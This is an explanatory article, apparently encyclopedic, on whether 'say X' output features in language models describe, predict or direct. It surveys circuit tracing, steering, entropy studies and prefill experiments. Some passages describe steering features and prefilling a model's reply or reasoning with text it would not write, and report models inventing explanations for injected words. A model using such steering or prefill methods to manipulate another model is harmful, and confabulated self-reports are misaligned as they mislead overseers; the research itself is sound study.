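# Directive content in the output features of language models

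## What output features are, and what it means to describe or to direct

Output features are parts of a language model's internal activity whose main measurable effect is to make particular words or behaviours more or less likely. A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how these networks produce their text, have extracted millions of features from them. Many features respond to something in the text the model is processing, such as a city, a legal topic or a line of code, but the most visible effect of an output feature is on what the model writes. When one becomes active, it can make "Austin" a more likely next word, or a refusal a more likely reply. Researchers tend to name output features for these effects ("say Austin", for instance), so the names are phrased as commands.

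It is unclear whether output features have anything like the content of an order, although their names suggest that they do. Philosophers distinguish states that represent how things are, such as beliefs, from states that represent what is to be done, such as intentions. They also recognise states that represent nothing and only cause something to happen, like the fall of a domino. An output feature could in principle be any of these, depending partly on how the model works and partly on what counts as representation.

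### From text to the next token

Software first splits a text into tokens, the words or word fragments that a model takes in and puts out. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and at each step it gives each one a probability of coming next. After "To be or not to", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a model might give "be" the highest probability.

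Most of these networks are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can take on information from the noun that "it" stands for. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Each component takes the current vector as input and adds its output to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

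At the top of the stack the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, the unembedding matrix. The result is one score per token, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e$, about 2.7, so a component that adds a few points to one logit can make an unlikely token the most probable one. The network outputs only these probabilities. A separate, simple procedure then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Under sampling, a token with a probability of 80 per cent is still not chosen about one time in five. The procedure appends the chosen token to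 the text, and the whole process repeats.

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each component does, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights further so that it holds a conversation, follows instructions and turns down some requests. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer from the use of next-token prediction in pretraining that a model does nothing but predict tokens. The same mistake is possible with output features. The "say Austin" feature may turn out to be a prediction, but this needs its own argument and doesn't follow just from the model being a predictor.

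### Features and how researchers find them

Individual neurons in a network are hard to interpret because each usually responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. The unit of interest is therefore a direction in the model's activity, meaning a particular pattern across many activation values.

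A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers from the model, rewrites it as a much longer list of $m$ feature activities, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual pair of equations:

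$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of offsets, and $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. The encoder measures how well $\mathbf{x}$ matches each feature's row, and a feature is active only if its match is good enough. The second equation is the decoder, which produces the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Its matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a second list of offsets. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and having many features active at once.

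*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) writes the same reconstruction as a sum, which makes a single feature's contribution easier to see:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{x}_0 + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}_0$ is a constant starting point, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (its column in the decoder), and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's strength on this input. Each feature adds its direction multiplied by its strength, so a feature with strength 0 adds nothing.

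A feature's encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and its decoder vector determines what the feature then adds to the model's state. The equations don't require the two vectors to concern the same subject. In an SAE they tend to be related, because the SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input.

A transcoder has a different job. It takes what goes into an MLP and tries to reproduce what comes out, so it imitates a step of computation where an SAE copies a state. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, built a cross-layer version. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

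$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ contains the feature activations at that layer, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the approximation of the layer's MLP output. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. A transcoder feature can correctly respond to one thing and write another. For example, it might respond to "Dallas" and write something that later layers use as "Texas".

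Ameisen and colleagues found that features at the two ends of the network are the easiest to label. Input features, common in early layers, respond to specific tokens or families of related tokens. Output features, common in late layers, promote specific tokens or families of tokens. The features in the middle are more abstract and harder to interpret. An output feature labeled "say X" promotes X, which may be one token or a whole class. For example, when the model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a group of features called "say a sport" raised the logits of basketball, football and other sports.

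### Reading off and testing what a feature promotes

The quickest way to see what a feature promotes is the logit lens. It skips all the remaining layers and multiplies the feature's decoder direction directly by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{logit weights of feature } i = W_U\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The product has one entry per token. Ignoring a rescaling near the end of the model, each entry is how much one unit of the feature's activity adds directly to that token's logit. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, ran this calculation on features from GPT-2 small. Some, which they called prediction features, raised the logits of a recognisable set of tokens, such as digits or words in capitals. Suppression features lowered the logits of a set of tokens. Partition features raised the logits of about half the vocabulary and lowered the rest, depending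 on whether a token began with a space or a capital letter.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists a typical say-X feature from layer 26 of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Its label is "say 'philosophy'", and its highest and lowest logit weights are as follows.

| Most promoted tokens | Weight | Most suppressed tokens | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| phil | 19.50 | Somali | −18.63 |
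| Philosoph | 17.75 | PACK | −18.50 |
| Philosophy | 17.50 | Labrador | −17.88 |
| 哲学 ("philosophy" in Chinese) | 17.25 | Mahm | −17.75 |
| 柏 (first character of Plato's name in Chinese) | 17.25 | Canadians | −17.63 |
| philosophy | 16.38 | Raf | −17.38 |
| Thai | 16.25 | 加拿大 ("Canada" in Chinese) | −17.38 |

The promoted tokens share a theme across two languages, except for "Thai". The suppressed tokens have no obvious theme, which Bloom and Lin found is typical. The feature is active on roughly one token in a thousand. Neuronpedia gives no source for the label and shows no passages on which the feature was active, so a visitor can check the label against the feature's effects but not against what activates it.

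The lens measures a feature's direct contribution to the logits. Bloom and Lin caution that this is only part of the feature's effect, because later layers also respond to what it writes. *Query Lens* extends the method to include these indirect effects and show them alongside the inputs that activate the feature. *Sparse Readout Prism* points out that a lens reading depends on the unembedding matrix as well as the model's state.

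Researchers use the word "say" loosely. For example, Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced an automatic labelling tool and tried it on a feature in Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B. The tokens that the logit lens listed for this feature had nothing to do with the number 8. But in every passage that the tool examined, the token immediately after the feature's peak was "8", and the tool labelled the feature "say 8". Lin describes features like this one as "predicting" the next token and, in the same passage, calls them "say" features. The label can therefore mean either that a feature pushes the model toward a token or that the token regularly follows the feature.

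To find out what a feature causes, researchers steer the model by changing the feature's activity, then observe what the model writes. Multiplying the activity by a factor $M$ changes the feature's contribution to the state by $(M-1)\,f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$. A factor of 0 removes the feature, a factor of −1 reverses it, and a large factor exaggerates it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) illustrates the effect with a model that normally says it has no personal preferences when asked about its tastes. With a set of "pirate" features switched on, it answered that its favourite activity was plundering for treasure. Steering gives good evidence that a feature has an effect but much weaker evidence about what the feature represents, since a state with no content could have the same effect.

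### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025), which Anthropic published together with *Circuit Tracing*, gives the fullest public account of a "say" feature at work. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model gets there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or has memorised the answer.

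The researchers could not trace the model's own neurons in any readable way, so they built a replacement model in which 30 million cross-layer transcoder features stand in for the MLPs. For a given prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns fixed and added correction terms for whatever the features failed to capture. They then drew an attribution graph whose nodes are active features, input tokens, correction terms and possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activity times a weight, which measures how well the direction the first feature writes lines up with the direction the second responds to. The researchers removed the arrows and nodes that mattered little, then grouped the remaining features by hand.

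In the simplified graph, features for "Dallas" excite a "Texas" group, and features for the word "capital" excite a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. Together, these two groups excite a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit of "Austin". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups also each raise "Austin" directly, and some arrows run straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". The two-step route therefore works alongside something more like a memorised association.

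Late in the network, Lindsey and colleagues also found a feature that is active where "Austin" is the likely next token but lowers the logit of "Austin". They suspect that features of this type regulate how confident the model's output is, but are unsure of their exact role.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, forcing its activity to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

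In their most telling test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found that features for California had replaced the "Texas" group. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with other places also worked, although they had to inject the new features more strongly when the place was not a US state.

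Some steps in this account deserve more trust than others. Ameisen and colleagues found that their replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time on a varied set of prompts. The corrections close that gap for any one prompt, but they do not guarantee that the replacement reaches the answer in the same way as the original. Some of the agreement between the graph and the inhibition tests is also built into the procedure, because the researchers hold the early layers at fixed values while they intervene. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in what the model writes, such as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento". They also report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. The Dallas circuit shows that a model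 can work this way, but it can't be used to estimate how often models do.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released the method as a software library, *circuit-tracer*, so outsiders can now draw similar graphs for open models. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used this approach to compare Dallas and Oakland prompts and found a split between features much like the one in Haiku. Features that carried over from one city to the other were early in the network, at layer 6.3 on average, while say-X features, which mainly promote a particular output, were at layer 16.4 on average.

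### Content, and two ways of having it

It is easy to say what the "Texas" group represents. It becomes active when Texas is relevant, and when researchers replace it with the "California" group, the model continues as it would for California. Researchers know the causal role of the "say Austin" group about as well, but it is much harder to say what that group represents.

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as the ink of a written word. The content is what the state represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes interpretability researchers for using "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in the model's activity and sometimes a property of the world, such as positive sentiment. SAEs, transcoders,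 the logit lens and steering all describe vehicles, by showing when they are active and what they cause. Someone can know all of that about the "say Austin" group and still not know what its content is, or whether it has any.

Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system, and so to drive appropriate behaviour. The "Texas" feature fits this definition well, but the "Say Austin" feature fits it less well because it most plausibly concerns a token that the model itself is about to produce.

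*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) illustrates the difference between describing and directing with a classic example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The same words on a grocery list can tell a shopper what to buy or record what the shopper has already bought. Suppose the list includes butter but the bag has none. If it is a shopping list, the bag's contents are wrong and the shopper should go back for butter, but if it is an inventory, the list is wrong and someone should correct it.

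Content like the inventory's is descriptive, meaning that it represents how things are and can be true or false. Content like the shopping list's is directive, meaning that it specifies what is to be done and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. Some writers call these "indicative" and "imperative" content. Millikan defines both in terms of use. A representation is directive when its function is to guide whatever uses it into bringing about the condition it represents. The desire to square the circle is directive even though it can never be satisfied. A representation is descriptive when some condition has to hold for the things that use it to function properly. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet helps someone stay dry only if the umbrella is there, which is what makes it a belief about where the umbrella is.

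The test of who is at fault applies to a language model, up to a point. Suppose the "say Austin" group is strongly active and "Austin" gets a probability of 80 per cent, but the random draw lands on "the". If the group's content was that the next token would be "Austin", the content was false. If its content was an instruction to produce "Austin", the instruction was not carried out, but there was nothing wrong with the instruction. The activity in the network is the same in both cases, so it does not settle which content the group had. The group also helps to bring about the token, which an inventory never does, but this does not settle the question either, because a forecast can help to make itself true, as a published warning of a bank run sometimes does.

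Going further requires a theory of content, an account of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another, or anything at all. In causal theories, content depends on what brings a state about, so the "say Austin" group would represent something like a request for the capital of Texas. In informational theories, content depends on what could be learned from the state's presence. The group carries information about both the preceding text and the next token, so these theories may not settle which it represents. Both approaches have trouble explaining error, because if a state represents whatever causes it or goes along with it, it is hard to see how it could ever misrepresent. A third family of theories appeals to function and use. Millikan's theory, which belongs to this family, ties content to what a type of state has done in the past that explains why the type persists. A representation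 can then have a function that it often fails to perform, just as the eyeblink reflex has the function of protecting the eye even though most blinks keep nothing out. A language model has no ancestors, but training does something comparable to natural selection when it keeps the weights that improve performance and alters those that do not. Anyone who rejects that comparison needs another source of function, while accepting it raises the questions of what the "say Austin" features contributed during training that explains why they are there, and which later parts of the network depend on them for that contribution.

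When Claude 3.5 Haiku has processed the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" but has not yet produced a token, the "say Austin" group is active. The question is what content, if any, this activity has. It might be a report that the text so far calls for the capital of Texas, a forecast that "Austin" comes next, an instruction to the rest of the network to produce "Austin", or some mixture of these. It might also have no content and only cause the word "Austin".

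## The view that output features describe the context or predict the next word

One answer to the question about "say Austin" is that the label is misleading, and the features have descriptive content rather than giving instructions. On this view, they differ from the "Texas" features only in what they describe. On the context reading, the "say Austin" features describe the text so far as a place where "Austin" fits. On the forecast reading, they predict that the next token will be "Austin".

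The two are easy to confuse because they are nearly always true together in ordinary text. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss a general form of this difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a certain brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. The correlation doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and is always right. The same problem arises for "say Austin", so deciding between the two readings requires cases where one is true and the other is false, and a reason other than correlation for preferring one.

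### A place where "Austin" fits

The view that output features describe the context is based on the transformer's architecture. When a transformer processes a position in a text, it has access only to the token there and the tokens before it. Everything a feature carries about the next token therefore comes from the text so far, and it is natural to suppose that the feature describes that text. Similarly, a pupil who marks a gap in a grammar exercise as "noun needed" is describing the printed sentence, and the mark is right or wrong whatever anyone later writes in the gap. "Say a capital" could be a mark of this sort, and "say Austin" a more specific one. The unembedding matrix would then convert the marks into scores, and the sampling procedure would pick a word, which would be the only step resembling a choice.

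The weak point of this view is that "fits" is ambiguous. "Austin" might fit because it is the correct answer, because it is grammatical, or because people often write it in such places, and a word can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate training with the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*. After "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the word "fashion" fits about as well as "way". If a feature's content is that a word fits, something has to determine which standard of fit is relevant, and the obvious place to look is the training.

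### What next-token training rewards

The loss in pretraining, the number that training works to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, $t^*$:

$$L = -\log p_{t^*}$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. After "unhappy in its own", the loss depends only on the probability of "way", the actual next word. Probability given to "fashion" does not lower the loss, however well the word fits.

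To see what this means for an output feature, take a token with logit $z$ and write $R$ for the sum of $e^{z_s}$ over all the other tokens. The token's probability and its odds are then

$$p = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z}+R}, \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{e^{z}}{R}$$

If a feature adds $d$ to this logit and leaves the others alone, the new odds are

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{e^{z+d}}{R} = e^{d}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

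Suppose "Austin" starts at a probability of 0.10, which is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. A feature that adds 2 to its logit multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7.39. The odds become 0.82, and the probability becomes 0.82/1.82, or about 0.45.

Whether that push helps depends on how the text goes on. If the next token is "Austin", the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.80. If it is anything else, the loss rises by 0.49, because every other token has lost about 39 per cent of its probability. On average, then, the push pays if "Austin" follows in more than about a quarter of the passages where the feature is active. Training also adjusts the size of the push, according to the slope of the loss:

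$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = y_t - p_t$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The gradient on a token's logit averages to zero only when the model's probability for that token matches how often it comes next, so adding 2 to the logit for "Austin" is right if "Austin" follows in 45 per cent of these passages. People judge weather forecasters by the same standard. It should rain on 45 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 45 per cent chance of rain.

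An output feature then looks like what the statistician I. J. Good called weight of evidence. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the next token is "Austin" and $E$ the pattern in the text that the feature responds to. Bayes' rule in logarithmic form is

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(\neg A\mid E)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} + \log\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid \neg A)}$$

The last term, the weight of the evidence, adds to the log odds just as a feature's push does. A push of 2 is correct if the pattern is 7.4 times as common before "Austin" as before other tokens.

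Output features do not match weights of evidence exactly. Weights of evidence can be added correctly only when the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, and the "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin" features all depend on the same few words. Training adjusts all the features together, so it makes their total right without making each contribution right. This may be why Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that is active where "Austin" is likely but lowers its logit, since evidence that the sum counts twice has to be subtracted somewhere. If output features were commands, the same circuit would contain a command to say "Austin" and a command not to. The suppressing feature gives some support to the forecast reading, though nobody has shown that it corrects for overlap.

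### When the description is wrong

Anyone who reads a feature as a description has to say when that description would be false, and the information the feature carries isn't enough to settle this. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person reaches left for objects on the right, even though the states of their visual system carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

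If output features describe the context, the conditions under which they are accurate differ from those that apply if they predict the next word. Suppose that the "say Austin" features are active in each of the following cases, and that a word fits the context when it is the correct answer.

| Case | "Austin" fits here | The next token is "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| An encyclopedia asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas and continues "Austin" | True | True |
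| A weak pupil's answer sheet has the same question and continues "Houston" | True | False |
| A quiz contestant, asked about Oakland instead, answers "Austin" | False | True |
| A model generates a reply to the Dallas question and the random draw lands on "the" | True | False |

The pupil and contestant examples distinguish the readings, and in both the pretraining loss supports the reading that the feature predicts the next word. The push toward "Austin" raises the loss on the pupil's answer sheet, even though "Austin" is the right answer, and lowers it on the contestant's transcript, even though the answer is wrong.

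Pretraining therefore rewards a network for keeping track of who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labels for author type. A linear classifier recovered the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89 per cent of what it generated was consistent with that type. The network represented likely authors rather than a single set of facts about the invented world, because this helped it predict the text.

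A forecast can also be wrong by degrees. If a feature brings "Austin" to 45 per cent and another token follows, that alone doesn't make the forecast wrong, just as a dry day doesn't make a forecast of a 45 per cent chance of rain wrong. On the more careful version of the forecast reading, a feature with a push of $d$ represents the odds of "Austin" as $e^d$ times what they would be on the rest of the evidence. This is false if, over many such passages, the word appears much more or less often than those odds imply.

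### Forecasts that make themselves true

During pretraining, a model's predictions have no effect on the text, because the next token is always the one the author wrote. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) therefore describes a pretrained model as a passive observer with no incentive to model the consequences of its own outputs.

The main objection to the forecast reading arises when a model generates text, because the sampling procedure then draws the next token from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives "Austin" 45 per cent, "Austin" will come up in about 45 per cent of many draws, and if the model had given it 20 per cent, it would have come up in about 20 per cent. The probabilities are calibrated by construction, so no run of outcomes could count against them, which makes it strange to call them a forecast.

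A defender of this view can reply that what a feature represents depends on what training selected it for. A clerk who has spent years guessing the next word in old letters is still guessing the next word when an employer starts mailing the guesses as new letters. This is a good reply for a model that has only been pretrained.

Another reply is that the feature may instead forecast how the author of a text like this one would continue. Sampling can't make that forecast true, and it is false if people who write such texts tend to continue differently. But most generated text has no author whose continuation the model could get wrong. This reply also brings the view closer to the context reading, since "what people would write here" is one thing "fits" can mean.

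The objection also has a limit, because a state can be a prediction even if it helps to bring about what it represents. A warning of a bank run, for example, can help to cause the run and still be a prediction.

### Predicting and intending

Anscombe, whose shopper with the grocery list illustrated the difference between describing and directing, began *Intention* (1957) by contrasting two sentences about the speaker's own future. "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, and "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention. Either may fail to come true, but they have different grounds. Someone who predicts being sick has evidence, such as nausea, while someone who intends to take a walk has reasons for walking, such as the fine weather, and needn't have studied their own habits to find out what they are about to do.

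For "say Austin", the reasons to say the word are nearly the same as the evidence that it will come next. Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas, which is a reason to say "Austin" and also evidence that a competent writer will say it. The two differ for the pupil's answer sheet, where a string of wrong answers above the Dallas question is evidence that the pupil will write "Houston" but not a reason to write it. A pretrained network ought to follow the evidence, because that lowers its loss, so its output features rest on evidence, as predictions do. Someone who favours intention can answer that Anscombe was writing about people, who can say why they are doing something, and that it's unclear what would count as a reason for one feature in a network. But that answer weakens the case for intentions at least as much as the case for predictions.

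On one theory in neuroscience, active inference, the contrast is less sharp than Anscombe made it. Karl Friston and the theory's other defenders hold that perception and movement both serve to reduce prediction error, and that the brain's motor signals are predictions. To raise an arm, the motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of what the muscles and joints would sense if the arm were up. The arm is down, so the prediction is false, and reflexes contract the muscles until the mismatch is gone. If this is right, a state can move an arm by being a prediction, and the fact that the "say Austin" features produce the word "Austin" is no evidence against the forecast reading.

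The critic replies with the grocery-list test. When the predicted and actual positions of the arm differ, the nervous system moves the arm to match the prediction, just as a shopper changes what is in the bag to match the list. A signal with that role is an instruction, even if the theory calls it a prediction. Friston's side can answer that one kind of signal both predicts and instructs, and that the weight the nervous system gives to incoming sensation determines whether it revises the prediction or moves the arm.

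It matters, then, what a language model does about a mismatch. If the model gives "Austin" a high probability and the draw lands on "the", nothing in the network changes "the" to "Austin". The network takes "the" as input and makes its next forecast from there. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how. They used entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

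Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads. Researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, a fixed context, appended one token from somewhere in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and measured the entropy of its probabilities for the token after that. Entropy rose when the appended token was more surprising than the model's previous probabilities implied, and fell when it was less surprising. Both the pretrained and post-trained versions behaved this way. The researchers also found directions inside the network that track surprise, and steering the model toward high surprise raised its entropy. A system that becomes less certain after a failed prediction is revising the prediction, as it should if the prediction is a description.

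### What post-training changes

After pretraining, developers train the network to produce good replies, and this weakens the argument from the loss. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that pretraining is usually the largest step in computing power, time and cost, but that fine-tuning on human ratings then moves the weights toward outputs that people approve of. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole reply, the reply gets a score, and training changes each logit along the way in proportion to

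$$r\,(s_t - p_t)$$

Here $r$ is how much better than average the reply scored, and $s_t$ is 1 for the token the model produced at that point and 0 for the others. The expression looks almost the same as the one for pretraining, but $s_t$ marks the model's own output, whereas $y_t$ marked a token that somebody else had written. There is therefore no independent next token for a forecast to match. If a push toward "Austin" grows stronger, that is because replies containing "Austin" scored well.

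On theories that tie content to function, this is a reason to think that output features change function or acquire a second one. Defenders of the forecast view can reply that a pretrained model is a simulator that can produce any of the characters in its training data. On this view, post-training selects one of these characters, the helpful Assistant, and the "say Austin" features then forecast what the Assistant will say. Asvin G. and Lindsey trace this reply to the pseudonymous writer Janus and the philosopher Murray Shanahan. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models represent the world but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals.

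Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that post-training moves a model some way from simulating a character toward acting as one. Their main evidence is that post-trained models are far more certain when continuing their own text. The median entropy of the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Because chat replies and web text differ in more than who wrote them, they also had five models from different developers answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy on every model's answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The pretrained Llama showed no such gap.

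The researchers found a similar result for the topics of replies. They sampled 50 replies to each of eight open prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain what is interesting about it. On all eight, the post-trained model picked its most common topic more often than the pretrained model did, and it used fewer topics overall. The food prompt doesn't favour any particular food, so a good forecaster of an unknown writer would spread the probability over many foods. A model that has effectively settled on one before its first token looks more like it is choosing a food than forecasting one.

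But the self-recognition effect appeared in a stage of post-training that doesn't use rewards. Across successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion weights, the gap between the model's own text and other models' text first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the network to predict example replies with the same loss as in pretraining. At that stage, the gap appeared only in text formatted as the Assistant's. Training on pairs of better and worse replies extended it to other formats, and reinforcement learning widened it. Asvin G. and Lindsey say they can't fully explain why methods that don't train a model on its own output should have this effect. One possibility they raise is that post-training makes the model more confident in Assistant text, so it meets fewer surprising tokens there, and the mechanism already present after pretraining then lowers its entropy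 further. If so, the model would only have become better at predicting one character, itself.

### Asking a model whether it meant a word

People can usually tell afterwards whether they meant to say something or it slipped out. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, who also led the study of the Dallas prompt, tested several of Anthropic's Claude models for a similar ability. The test relies on prefilling, in which a person writes the beginning of a model's reply, or all of it, and the model continues as if it had written those words.

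Lindsey gave the model an ordinary sentence, like one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asked it to reply immediately with the word that came to mind. He then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically said it was an accident.

A model could disown a prefilled word by working out afresh, from the sentence, what it would have said, or by using its state from before the word appeared. To test which, Lindsey added a pattern for the prefilled word to the model's internal activity while it processed the sentence, before the answer. To get the pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activity before talking about 100 other words. He repeated the test with 50 random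 pairs of sentence and word, at five strengths and many layers, and had another model judge whether each reply disowned the word.

With the matching pattern in place, Claude Opus 4.1 was less likely to call the word an accident and often invented an explanation of why it had come to mind. The pattern for a random other word served as a control, to check whether the disturbance alone was responsible. Adding the matching pattern after the prefilled answer, during the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. The effect was strongest when the pattern was added a little over halfway through the network, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed it more than the other models.

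The experiment is good evidence that these models sometimes check a word against an earlier internal state instead of just rereading the text, but weaker evidence that this state was an intention. Lindsey describes the state as the model's prior predictions of the next token, and calls them "intentions" in the Assistant's case because the sampler draws from the Assistant's predictions. Someone who thinks output features predict the next word can accept every result and say that a model outputs "I meant it" when the word agrees with its own earlier prediction. Someone who thinks they describe the context can say that a pattern for "bread" spread over the sentence might make bread seem relevant, so that "bread" becomes a reasonable answer to the question. Lindsey checked whether the model could still transcribe the sentence, which guards against the pattern having overwritten the text, but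 a sentence can remain readable and still acquire an association with bread.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found a comparable check in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and had it report whether someone had prefilled the answer. In the five topics they tested, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the information the model had stored while processing the request with what it stores for a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the other. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model apparently compares the request with the answer only when it has to report.

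Whether a model judges a text to be its own is largely separate from whether it continues along the same lines. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected low-stakes choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, on which a model was consistent across seven rewordings. They then prefilled an argument for the option it normally rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 per cent of these prefills as not its own, depending on where the researchers inserted them, and it never denied writing text that it had written. When the argument was inserted into its reasoning, the model returned to its usual choice in 48.6 per cent of cases, often without identifying the text as foreign. When the argument was inserted at the start of the answer, in 28 per cent of cases the model identified the text as foreign but still argued for the option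 it normally rejects.

The model's returns to its usual choice are the best evidence here against a purely descriptive reading. Llama adjusted its forecasts after a surprising token, but this model brought the text back in line with what it normally writes. Similarly, a shopper whose basket doesn't match the shopping list changes the basket to fit the list. Even so, an accurate forecaster of the Assistant might produce the same words, because a character who prefers indie games and has just praised blockbusters might well change course.

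## The view that output features are instructions

On the instruction view, a single output feature is an instruction, like an item on a shopping list, and the label "say Austin" is literally correct. The feature's content is that "Austin" is to come next, and the rest of the network uses the feature to produce it.

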